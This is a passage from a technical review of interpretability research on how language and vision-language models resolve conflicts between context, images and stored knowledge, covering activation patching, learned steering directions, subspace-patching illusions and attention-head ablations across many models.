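If layers 12 to 16 write the choice, the residual stream should contain it after layer 16. Because there are only two options, Minder and colleagues guessed that a single direction might be enough. Let $u$ be a vector of length one. The component of a state $h$ along $u$ is $(u\cdot h)\,u$, and the rest of the state is $h-(u\cdot h)\,u$. The intervention keeps the rest of the target run's state and takes the component along $u$ from the source run:

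$$\tilde h = h_{\text{target}} - (u\cdot h_{\text{target}})\,u + (u\cdot h_{\text{source}})\,u.$$

Suppose that the state has only two coordinates and $u=(1,0)$. The target run, told to use the context, has the state $(6,2)$, and the source run, told to ignore it, has $(-6,5)$. Their components along $u$ are 6 and −6, so

$$\tilde h = (6,2) - 6\,(1,0) + (-6)\,(1,0) = (-6,2).$$

The second coordinate is still 2, so anything that the target run encodes there survives. Swapping the whole state would have given $(-6,5)$.

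In the real model, the state has 4,096 coordinates and $u$ has to be learned. Minder and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained $u$ to make the source run's answer as probable as possible after the swap. The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability.

They then steered the model without a source run, by deleting the instruction from the prompt and setting the component along $u$ to 6 to select the context or −6 to select stored knowledge. The fine-tuned model reached a paired accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it received written instructions and no steering.

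The same direction also worked in related models that had no training on the task. With it, the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model did even better than the steered fine-tuned model when its prompt contained ten worked examples, but scored 0% without them. Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to the base model's lack of instruction training. They also found usable directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

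### Does the model make this choice without an instruction?

The 73% result shows that later layers of the untuned model respond to this direction, but not that the direction determines the answer when a user simply supplies a document. Without an instruction, the model may never represent a choice, and support for London and Paris may just accumulate, as it does in the eight-layer network. Steering could still work then, because an instruction-tuned model has learned to follow requests such as "ignore the text above".

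Minder and colleagues argue that the direction is fundamental. Across versions of Llama, they found a correlation of 0.908 between paired accuracy and how far apart the two instructions push the component along $u$. But those prompts also contain instructions. A better test would be to record the component on conflicts without instructions and check whether it predicts which source wins. Zhao and colleagues trained probes on such conflicts in Llama 3 8B, and the probes kept improving until layer 16. This is consistent with the direction being fundamental, although the probes may rely on other directions or on the subject of the question.

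Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Minder and colleagues' method as a baseline on four models in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. On Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names, steering towards stored knowledge raised the share of stored answers by 4 to 26 percentage points, and steering towards the context raised the share of context answers by 3 to 9 points. In Llama, stored answers rose from 33.7% to 53.5%, but context answers rose only from 49.4% to 52.3%. The method therefore affects ordinary conflicts, but much less completely than the original results suggest. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which searched the first 256 tokens of a free-form reply for each answer.

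Lou and colleagues also derived a direction without using instructions. They averaged the states at the answer position for questions alone, subtracted the average for the same questions preceded by a false passage, and added multiples of the difference at one layer. The two sets of prompts differ in more than the source, since only one includes a passage, so they built a second direction using irrelevant passages as a control. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched stored knowledge when the model was steered towards it, and the percentage that matched the context when it was steered towards the context.

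| Dataset | Stored: unsteered | Stored: conflicting passages | Stored: irrelevant passages | Context: unsteered | Context: conflicting passages | Context: irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9 | 86.5 | 74.0 | 81.7 | 96.5 | 83.2 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | 73.5 | 62.1 | 27.4 | 44.5 | 34.0 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 29.7 | 57.0 | 47.5 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 55.1 |

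Lou and colleagues stress that the conflicting passages work best. But when steering towards stored knowledge, the irrelevant passages provide 48 to 82% of the gain that the conflicting ones do. Much of the direction may encode that the prompt contains a passage, and removing that information would make the model answer as though it had received only the question. When steering towards the context, the irrelevant passages help much less on ParaConflict and do harm on CounterFact, so the conflict seems to contribute to the effect.

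Pushing along the direction towards stored knowledge lowered accuracy from 100% to between 81 and 98%, depending on the dataset, when there was no conflicting passage. If the direction only selected a source, this should have made no difference. Lou and colleagues describe their direction as "a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism".

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that a single control switches models equally well in both directions. In three small models, it used a multiplier of 30 to restore the true answer against an authoritative false passage, but only −3 to make the models copy from a vague one. At the best layers, the intervention restored the true answer on 25 to 74% of items and induced copying on 15 to 46%. The two tests used different passages, which may explain some of the asymmetry.

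In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended Minder and colleagues' method to six vision-language models. They had to locate the layers in fine-tuned versions because the original models followed both instructions on too few items. With written instructions, the original models' average paired accuracy was 14.7%. Using the learned directions instead of instructions raised it to 37.7%, while random directions gave 5.9%. The researchers conclude only that such a direction is "reachable", not that the original models already used it. The 73% in Llama can fairly be read the same way.

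### Two answers in the weights

A model can also learn contradictory facts in training, in which case neither answer comes from the prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* studied this by training four models further on invented biographies. A thousand people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer, and another thousand had only one. A typical prompt was "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

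Suppose the model answers with one of Cavalli's two universities. The experimenters took a source prompt about someone with a single biography who attended the other one. They swapped one layer's attention output at the answer position and counted how often Cavalli's answer changed. With layers counted from 0, the best results were:

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
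| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 48 | 0.90 | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 of 16 | 0.88 | 72.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 28 of 32 | 0.88 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33 of 36 | 0.92 | 62.6% |

These layers are much later than Minder and colleagues' layers 12 to 16 of 32, but the comparison is misleading because the source prompt here supplies the other university itself. This swap resembles their searches for the two answers, which also led to late layers. It would point to late layers even if the model had chosen between the biographies much earlier. Searching for where the model makes that choice would require two prompts about Cavalli that request different biographies.

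The experimenters also copied activations from a second version of each model, trained on the same people but without the contradictory biographies. This let them use the same prompt for both runs, but these swaps also carry the answer itself. Swaps again worked best in layers near the top, where they changed 21 to 67% of answers about invented people and 14 to 43% of answers about real subjects.

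The lens readings have a similar limitation. In GPT-2 XL, certainty rose at the same rate for both versions until layer 40 of 48, then fell only for the contradictory one. *Where Knowledge Collides* infers that the conflict arises in those last layers, but those layers may just be where both answers become readable.

The experimenters found no universal circuit for settling these conflicts. They took the heads that were among the top contributors to either answer in at least half of the cases, which gave 5 to 27 heads per model. Patching these heads changed only 5 to 52% of answers about invented people and 3 to 29% about real subjects. But the experimenters had ranked heads by how much each contributes to the logits of the two answers. A head that only selects between biographies would score close to zero on that measure, so the search is weak evidence against a shared choice mechanism.

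### The pair of prompts determines the result

Patching can only transfer what differs between two runs. If both prompts contain the same instruction, the layers that process it look unimportant, even when the answer depends heavily on them.

*How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?* (Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz, 2025) uses two prompts for Llama-3.2-1B that differ by one word. The first says that the capital of France is Paris, then that it is Berlin, then "Now I will give the correct answer", and ends with "The capital of France is". The second replaces "correct" with "incorrect". Both cities appear in the text, so the model can copy either, and the contrast is between true and false rather than between context and stored knowledge.

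The study swapped the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time, at every token position. At the changed word, layers 2 to 9 had the strongest effects, probably because restoring that word's state early on undoes the edit to the prompt. At the answer position, layers 6 to 15 had the strongest effects. These effects were larger when the false sentence came first, even though the task was the same. The study used only two facts, each in two orders, so the exact layers may not generalise.

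The next table compares what the prompts differed in with the layers that patching picked out at the answer position.

| Study | What differs between the prompts | Effective layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Instruction to use or ignore the context | 12–16 of 32 | 0.38–0.50 |
| Same study | Question, with the context ignored | 13–18 and 24 of 32 | 0.41–0.56 and 0.75 |
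| Same study | False capital, with the context used | 24 and above, of 32 | 0.75 and above |
| Naranjo Coronel and colleagues | "Correct" or "incorrect" | 6–15 of 16 | 0.38–0.94 |
| *Where Knowledge Collides* | Person, and so the university or employer | One late layer per model | 0.88–0.92 |

The first three rows come from the same fine-tuned model, so differences between models can't explain why their depths vary.

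### Directions that work without being used

Learning a direction adds another problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change the output as if the direction carried a feature, even though the network normally carries that feature elsewhere. They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns $x$ through the third unit alone. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

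Let the target run have $x=1$ and the source run $x=-1$, and take the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which ignores the working unit. The component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ in the target run and $-1/\sqrt2$ in the source run. Swapping it gives

$$(1,0,1) - \tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}\,v = (0,-1,1),$$

and the output is $2(-1)+1=-1$, exactly as in the source run. The difference in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one.

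Patching only the part of $v$ that later computation uses exposes this problem. Here that part is the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch changes nothing. Two natural checks, correlation and ablation, would miss the problem. The component along $v$ varies with the input, so it would correlate perfectly with behaviour. Ablating it also seems to show that the network depends on it, because setting the component to zero in the target run gives $(0.5,-0.5,1)$ and an output of 0.

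Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives something to someone, so "Mary" is the right next word. They trained a direction to transfer the order of the two names. Patching along this direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward block removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire block increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

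The label "dormant" is debatable. Makelov and colleagues point out that in the three-unit network, choosing different axes would make $v$ the working direction and the third unit a mixture of the other two kinds. They argue that the illusion is more likely inside feed-forward blocks than in the residual stream, because a block's output matrix maps at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero.

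Minder and colleagues' direction lies in the residual stream, and swapping the whole state at layer 16 also switched the source, unlike in the GPT-2 case, where swapping the whole block had no effect. The layer 16 result shows that the choice has reached that layer, but the learned direction might still produce part of its effect through coordinates that the instruction doesn't normally change.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how training encourages this. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and target states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the margin between the source and target answers, which shows how sensitive the margin is to each coordinate. For small changes, swapping the component along a unit vector $d$ changes the margin by

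$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

These effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole state, over any full set of perpendicular directions. The effect of swapping along one direction can therefore exceed that total only if some other direction has a negative effect.

In their example, $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$. The input changes the state only along $(1,0)$, and swapping along that direction has an effect of 1, the same as the whole swap. Swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354. Makelov and colleagues' illusion occurs when $w=(0,1)$, where the whole swap has no effect but swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

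Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training with it favours directions whose swap has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models on tasks such as grammatical agreement and sentiment. Just before the output, swapping directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than swapping the whole state on almost every task. In one small Qwen model, the effect was three times as large. Inside six models with up to a billion parameters, the same happened at most sites, including some where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Training the direction to match a target effect instead removed most of the excess.

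Minder and colleagues trained $u$ with cross-entropy, so its 83% isn't evidence that it isolates the choice. Paired accuracy counts only which answer the model gives, so it also hides any excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test conflicts between context and stored knowledge, but their remedy would be easy to apply at layer 16. A researcher could train a new direction to match the margin change from a whole-state swap, then use it on prompts without instructions. If it still controlled which source the model used, that would strengthen the case that the model itself uses a similar direction.

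## Causal experiments on images that contradict text or expectations

Experimenters can gradually weaken the evidence in an image, by blurring it or shrinking one object, without changing the prompt. They can't weaken a false sentence in a comparable way. This control over images has let researchers trace image evidence through the network in some detail. However, two studies appear to contradict each other, because removing a few attention heads favours the expected answer in one and the image answer in the other.

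### How an image enters the network

In most vision-language models, an encoder computes a vector for each patch of the image, and a projection maps those vectors into the language model's token embedding space. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) calls the projected vectors visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 of them per image, and later positions can attend to each one as they would to a word.

Vankadaru and DuTell compared eleven models, which cover eight designs. InstructBLIP condenses the image into 32 tokens with a module that also takes the question as input. Idefics2 condenses it into 64, and Gemma-3 pools its image tokens to 256. Fuyu has no encoder and projects raw patches directly, while Emu3 converts the image into about 4,000 discrete codes from its vocabulary. In Llama-3.2-Vision, every fifth layer has a *cross-attention* block through which all text positions can attend to the encoder's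 output, and the model adds no image tokens. LFM2-VL uses ordinary image tokens, but only 8 of its 30 layers contain attention.

### Image clarity and strength of expectation

The study's main conflicts come from WHOOPS, a set of synthetic pictures of odd scenes, each with a statement to complete. Between 391 and 425 pictures counted as conflicts, depending on the model. Given the clean picture, the models chose the answer that matched the image in 64 to 82% of these cases.

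Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted one formula to each model's answers:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{expectation wins})} = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c.$$

Here $\tau$ is the image's clarity, $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for a blur of radius $\sigma$. The strength of the expectation, $\pi$, is how far the expected answer leads without the image, compared with a typical item. In LLaVA-1.5, $a$ is 0.31 and $b$ is 0.22. A blur of radius 8 makes $\log\tau$ about −4.2, which multiplies the odds of the image winning by 0.27. Each extra unit of $\pi$ multiplies them by 0.80.

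Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma-3, the weight of expectation was not. The two effects add up without interacting, so a strong expectation doesn't make a model more sensitive to blur. In the models that received blur at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the image's influence by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak, moderate or strong.

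The formula describes overall tendencies but predicts individual answers poorly. It explains only 3 to 10% of the variation on new items. Given a random item where the image won and another where it lost, the formula ranks the win higher only 60 to 71% of the time.

LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, which removes most of a blur applied to the full-size file. Blurring before this step gave $a = 0.06$ instead of 0.31, which could easily have hidden the effect of clarity.

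The study also tested three commercial models using only their outputs. When the image was clean, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon followed it on 90%, 92% and 95% of their conflicts, respectively. Blur and noise lowered these shares in all three models, but only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a reliable effect of expectation.

### The object that contradicts the expectation

In the picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, only the eagle is unexpected. Such objects cover about a tenth of a typical picture but supply most of the evidence. In LLaVA-1.5, converting the object to greyscale lowered the margin (image answer minus stored answer) by 0.47. Converting everything else lowered it by 0.09, and converting an equally large region elsewhere lowered it by 0.03. Editing the object had the larger effect in ten of the eleven models, whether the edit was greyscale, blur or noise.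 In the eleventh, Gemma-3, this held for blur and noise but not clearly for greyscale.

When Vankadaru and DuTell restored only the object in a heavily blurred picture, all nine models they tested followed the image more often, by 10 to 35 percentage points. Restoring an equal area elsewhere in the picture changed the rate by −2 to +6 points.

They also predicted that sharpening the object in a clean picture, or raising its contrast, would make models answer from the image more often. This prediction failed in all nine models, with changes between −4.5 and +0.8 points. Cropping the picture to the object switched 13 to 29% of the expectation-based answers to image-based ones, but it also lost 7 to 19% of the more numerous answers that were already image-based. So poor visibility of the object apparently doesn't explain why a model ignores a clear picture.

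### Where the evidence moves

To measure transfer depth, the study patches states from a run on a greyscale copy of the picture into the run on the clean picture. The table shows the share of the greyscale effect reproduced by patching a single layer of the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5.

| Layer | Image positions | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
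| 18 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 21 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 28 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The answer position overtakes the image positions between layers 20 and 21, at a relative depth of 0.63. Patching four layers at a time gives a slightly earlier depth of 0.58. Across the eleven models, this coarser method gives depths from 0.53 (Llama-3.2) to 0.74 (Fuyu). LFM2-VL provides a check on the procedure because it has few attention layers. Its curves change in steps at those layers, as they should if attention moves the evidence.

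The range of 53 to 74% is specific to greyscale copies. With a blurred or noisy copy, the transfer came 1 to 9 percentage points earlier. With a different picture of the same scene, one that fits the expectation, it came 4 to 19 points later, at depths between 59 and 82%. Greyscale removes colour and keeps shape, while blur mostly removes shape and keeps colour, so colour may reach the answer a little later than shape. Vankadaru and DuTell mention this explanation but did not test it.

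Models also differ in the route that evidence takes to the answer position. In Gemma-3, much of it passes through the question first. In the experiment with different pictures of the same scene, the words of the question carried at most 4% of the effect in Fuyu and up to 60% in Gemma-3. Replacing the states of the question words alone reversed up to 6% of image wins in Fuyu and 71% in Gemma-3.

A late or failed transfer doesn't seem to explain why the image loses. Among the WHOOPS conflicts, transfer depth differed by at most 0.08 between runs that the image won and runs that it lost in every model compared, and none of the differences was reliable. But the study mapped only pictures whose margin changed by at least 0.5 in greyscale, so it leaves out those whose colour had little effect on the answer.

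The same transfer happens on pictures that agree with the model's expectation, at a depth within 0.06 of the depth for conflicts in all nine models examined. Before the run, Vankadaru and DuTell had defined "the same" depth as a difference reliably below 0.10. Six models met that standard, two had results too imprecise to tell, and in LFM2-VL the transfer came slightly but reliably earlier without a conflict. The sets of agreeing pictures were small, with 19 to 51 per model, but the evidence suggests that models use the same route to read images whether or not there is a conflict.

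The researchers also examined the form the evidence takes before it moves. In three LLaVA models, they removed the 256 directions, out of 4,096, along which the image tokens vary most. This reversed 34 to 42% of image wins but only 3 to 5% of stored-answer wins. But those directions hold 71 to 98% of the variation, so deleting them removes most of the image information. The researchers searched for a smaller set of directions that carried only the decision and found none. The removal result met all the study's criteria in four of six other architectures and failed in Gemma-3 and Idefics2.

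### Twenty heads that write the image answer

Vankadaru and DuTell next ranked attention heads by direct logit attribution on half of the WHOOPS conflicts. They took the 20 that pushed most towards the image answer and, on the other half, replaced those heads' outputs at the answer position with averages. They also tried amplifying the heads. If $\bar a$ is a head's average output and $a$ its output in the current run, the change is

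$$a \leftarrow \bar a + \gamma\,(a-\bar a),$$

so that $\gamma=0$ ablates the head, $\gamma=1$ leaves it alone and $\gamma=3$ triples its deviation from the average. The last column uses $\gamma=3$.

| Model | How the image enters | Image wins | Transfer depth | Image wins reversed by ablation | Highest for random heads | Stored-answer wins reversed by amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
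| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Encoder and projector | 74% | 0.57 | 11.8% | 0.7% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Encoder and projector | 73% | 0.58 | 10.5% | 1.4% | 14.0% |
| BakLLaVA-7B | Encoder and projector | 74% | 0.59 | 14.7% | 3.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Encoder and projector | 80% | 0.73 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 32 condensed tokens | 79% | 0.55 | 8.7% | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| Idefics2-8B | 64 condensed tokens | 82% | 0.57 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 12.9% |
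| LFM2-VL-3B | Tokens, few attention layers | 77% | 0.66 | 21.1% | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| Fuyu-8B | Raw patches | 68% | 0.74 | 11.5% | 0.8% | 18.1% |
| Emu3 | Discrete codes | 64% | 0.68 | 25.2% | 6.5% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Cross-attention | 75% | 0.53 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 256 pooled tokens | 81% | 0.59 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 15.8% |

Ablation reversed 4 to 25% of image wins in seven of the eight architectures. In Gemma-3, ten of the top 20 heads by direct attribution were in layer 0, and ablating them did almost nothing. Ablating the heads with the largest estimated total effect, which includes effects through later layers, reversed 7.4% of image wins. The amplification result for Gemma-3 uses this second set of heads, and the amplification result for Llama-3.2 uses only cross-attention heads.

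These heads contribute to the image answer, but ablating them leaves at least three quarters of image wins unchanged. Other heads may carry the same evidence, and later layers may compensate. Feed-forward blocks may also contribute much of the image answer's advantage. On ordinary visual questions, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes 48 to 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead to these blocks, measured where that growth peaks. The size of the ablation effect also depends on the procedure. The effect was 1.3% instead of 10.5% in an earlier run on LLaVA-1.5 that used different rules for selecting heads and scoring answers.

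The heads' position also depends on how they are ranked. In LLaVA-1.5, all 20 heads selected by direct attribution lie after the transfer depth, compared with only 12 of the 20 selected by estimated total effect. Ablating the second set reverses 14.7% of image wins, more than ablating the first. Direct attribution favours late heads here, as it does in text models.

Amplifying the heads recovered the image's answer in 12 to 33% of the conflicts that the stored answer had won, though each model had only 31 to 72 such conflicts. In eight of the nine models, this was more than amplifying random heads recovered. On ViLP, a second set of pictures, the same heads did better than random ones in five models, but tripling their deviation also reversed 3 to 12% of the image's wins. Vankadaru and DuTell also tried amplifying the heads only when a mid-layer reading favoured the stored answer. This produced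 a reliable gain on both sets of pictures only in Fuyu.

The heads aren't specific to conflicts either. Ablating them lowered the margin by 0.4 to 1.6 on pictures that agreed with the expectation and by 0.7 to 2.0 on pictures that contradicted it.

### Failed predictions and natural photographs

The study lists 19 tests whose criteria the researchers had fixed before the runs. Two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results, and the researchers could not complete three. They added the criterion for one of the two successful tests after seeing three models' results.

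The prediction about sharpening failed, and so did the test of amplification as a correction, which allowed a loss of at most 2% of image wins. Another failed prediction, about the source of the expectations, was that word counts in two public text collections would correlate with the strength of expected colours at 0.3 or more. The correlation never exceeded 0.18. A search for directions at the answer position that carry only the expectation also failed, because the directions it found carried the image's evidence too. Two more failures involve text that states an answer, which is closer to a conflict between text and image.

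The seventh failure was on natural photographs. NaturalBench asks the same yes-or-no question about two photographs with different correct answers, so whatever a model answers without an image is right for one and wrong for the other. The three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 percentage points less accurate when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without an image. Vankadaru and DuTell had predicted that editing the object in question would move the margin at least twice as much as editing the rest of the photograph. Editing the object moved it only 0.76 to 0.92 times as much, averaged over greyscale, blur and noise.

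This is partly because many questions concern a relation between two objects, so the second object is counted in "the rest". On questions about a single object, greyscaling that object had 1.6 to 2.0 times the effect of greyscaling everything else. The conflict is also different, because without an image these models mostly fall back on a habitual "yes" or "no" rather than on knowledge about the object.

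The mid-layer reading carried over to photographs, but the attempts at repair did not. After a correction for each model's habitual answer, a projection onto "yes" and "no" at about layer 20 ranked cases where the image won above cases where it lost 88 to 98% of the time. Steering attention towards the object changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points when the photograph contradicted the habitual answer. Adding a direction derived from the answer the model gives without the image raised accuracy in those cases by 2.9 to 13.6 points, but lowered it by 2.9 to 11.8 points when the photograph and habit agreed, for a small net loss. The study measured transfer depth only on WHOOPS and ViLP, so it is not yet known whether the depth is the same for photographs.

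### Heads that answer what is usual

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked five models two questions about the same picture. For a blue strawberry, they asked what colour this strawberry "here" is and what colour a strawberry "usually" is. The right answer to the second question is red, whatever the picture shows. The models answered that question correctly 92 to 96% of the time on ordinary pictures, but only 18 to 56% of the time on recoloured ones, mostly because they reported the colour shown.

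The experiments use only pictures for which a model answered both the "here" and the "usually" question correctly. Lietzow and colleagues swapped the state at the answer position between the two prompts, one layer at a time. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52% to 76% of the way through the model. Putting the "here" state into the "usually" prompt changed half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than the reverse swap did.

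They then swapped single heads and classified those with unusually large effects, which make up 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads. Some of these heads promote the swapped-in answer and others oppose it. The main ablation zeroes the outputs of only the promoting heads, between 8 and 24 per model.

| Model | Promoting heads | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
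| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Most of these heads write neither colour directly. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they attend to the image 19 to 24 percentage points less on average when the question says "usually". In PaliGemma, they attend to the image about equally in both cases but extract different information. A few late heads in every model write the answer directly. Ablating feed-forward blocks had a weaker effect, except in the smallest Qwen model, where it changed 74% of answers to "usually" questions.

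The pattern recurred on WHOOPS pictures, which involve more than colour and where ablation changed 38 to 59% of "usually" answers and 4 to 14% of "here" answers. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, with only 17 to 33 suitable pictures per model.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that following the image is the default, and that stored knowledge needs a small set of heads to override it.

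### Why the two ablations favour opposite answers

Both studies tested LLaVA-NeXT. In one, ablating 20 heads made the stored answer win in 11.8% of the cases the image had won. In the other, ablating 24 heads changed 75% of "usually" answers to image answers. A small example shows that both results can be true of one network.

Suppose some heads, the *image heads*, add 3.0 to the margin, and stored knowledge subtracts 1.0. Other heads, the *question heads*, respond to the word "usually" by cutting the image heads' contribution to 0.5.

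| Run | Image heads add | Stored knowledge adds | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | +3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | Image |
| "Usually" | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | Stored |
| "Usually", question heads ablated | +3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | Image |
| "Here", question heads ablated | +3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | Image |
| "Here", image heads ablated | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Stored |

Vankadaru and DuTell looked for image heads by asking only about the picture and ranking heads by how much each added to the image answer. Lietzow and colleagues varied only the question, so their method selects heads that respond to "here" or "usually". Without those heads, the model may answer the "usually" question as if it asked about the picture, which these models often do anyway. Lietzow and colleagues concede that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the network handles the two prompts.

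One of their checks supports this reading. When they selected heads by varying the picture and keeping the question fixed, ablating those heads changed 1.8 to 40.6% of "here" answers, compared with 0.8 to 7.5% in the main experiment. But the two sets of heads overlapped strongly, so the clean division in the example is too simple. Many heads seem to handle both the question and the picture.

The conclusion that vision is the default is therefore too general. It fits models that tend to describe the picture even when asked what is usual. But in the WHOOPS conflicts, where the prompt asks only about the picture, models still answered from expectation 18 to 36% of the time. A better experiment would pair each question with each picture, as Lietzow and colleagues propose, and test whether any heads matter more in the conflicting combination than the separate effects of question and picture would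 predict.

### Whether the ten-model study patched too early

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing the state at the last position almost never changed the answer. They argue that this kind of patching fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over the whole sequence. It may instead have failed because they patched before the evidence had reached the last position.

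A similar swap on the ViLP pictures offers a check. Vankadaru and DuTell ran LLaVA-1.5 on a picture that contradicts the expectation and replaced the model's states, four layers at a time, with states from a run on a picture of the same scene that fits the expectation. The table shows how often this reversed an answer that had followed the image.

| Depth at which the replaced layers begin | Image positions | Answer position |
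|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 0% |
| 0.38 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 85% | 29% |
| 0.62 | 68% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 75% |
| 0.88 | 23% | 93% |

In the ten-model study, this model's mean crossover was layer 13.5 of 32. If the patch was about two layers earlier, as in the published examples, its depth was roughly 0.36. Based on the table, 0 to 8% of answers should change at that depth, which is close to the 0 to 1% reported. In the final layers, the same swap at the answer position reversed 82 to 97% of image wins across eight architectures, so last-position patching does work in these models if it is applied late enough.

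Patching too early is a weaker explanation of the result for models with late crossovers. BLIP-2 crossed at 0.62, which would put its patch at about 0.56. InstructBLIP, which condenses images in the same way, already lost 42% of its image wins when Vankadaru and DuTell replaced the answer position in the four layers starting at 0.50. This comparison is loose because the two have different language models and replacing four layers does more than replacing one. Repeating the last-position patch in the upper layers of the original ten models would settle the question.

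The image answer can lead in the lens at layer 13 or 14, when hardly any evidence has arrived, because a lead can be very small. On ordinary questions, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* found that the correct answer in LLaVA-1.5 began to pull ahead only around layer 21, about where most of the evidence reaches the answer position. For this model, the crossover layer marks a slight lead several layers earlier.

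### Text that contradicts the image

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models images paired with contradictory captions. According to Lietzow and colleagues, Hua and colleagues traced the conflict to middle and late layers and identified candidate heads that route information from one source or the other. That evidence was correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model needs those heads.

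Vankadaru and DuTell report that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tied the choice of source to *unimodal uncertainty*, which is how unsure the model is when it has only the image or only the text. The formula for clarity and expectation follows a similar logic, since blur makes the image less informative and a strong expectation means the model is already fairly sure without the image.

Vankadaru and DuTell ran into such a conflict while trying to manipulate expectation. Before the prompt, they added a sentence saying that the expected object, such as a parrot, is what one would normally see. In the three LLaVA models, image wins fell from about 74% to between 16 and 19%. The fitted formula had predicted a drop less than half as large. Naming the answer lowered the margin by 1.8 to 2.0 beyond its effect on expectation, which is one reason the planned test of $b$ failed. The added sentence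 reduced image wins more than the strongest blur did, which left LLaVA-1.5 with 36%.

They also tested whether the same evidence passes through the same heads when it comes as text instead of an image. They gave the LLaVA models a sentence stating what each picture had shown, in place of the picture. The sentence overrode the stored answer 95 to 98% of the time, compared with about 75% for the picture. The top 20 heads for text and the top 20 for images had 6 to 10 heads in common, while random sets from the same layers would share one or two.

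Ablating the text heads reversed 6 to 15% of the cases where text had prevailed over stored knowledge, and 3 to 5% of the cases where an image had. Ablating the image heads reversed 9 to 16% of the image cases but at most 3% of the text cases. The two routes overlap only partly, contrary to the prediction of a single shared circuit. The experiment compares each kind of evidence with stored knowledge, and doesn't put a sentence and a picture in the same prompt.

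Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, did put the two together. Their questions contain a false premise, such as mentioning an object that isn't in the picture, and they call an answer that accepts the premise a hallucination. For every false question there is a neutral one about the same picture. The score for a run $x$ is

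$$L(x) = \log p(\text{premise's answer}\mid x) - \log p(\text{image answer}\mid x).$$

They copied one head's output from the neutral run into the false-premise run and measured the average change in $L$ over 256 examples. They call a head *hallucination-driving* if $L$ fell, because its original output had pushed the model towards the false premise, and *hallucination-resisting* if $L$ rose, because its original output had counteracted the premise. Both kinds are mostly in the middle to late layers.

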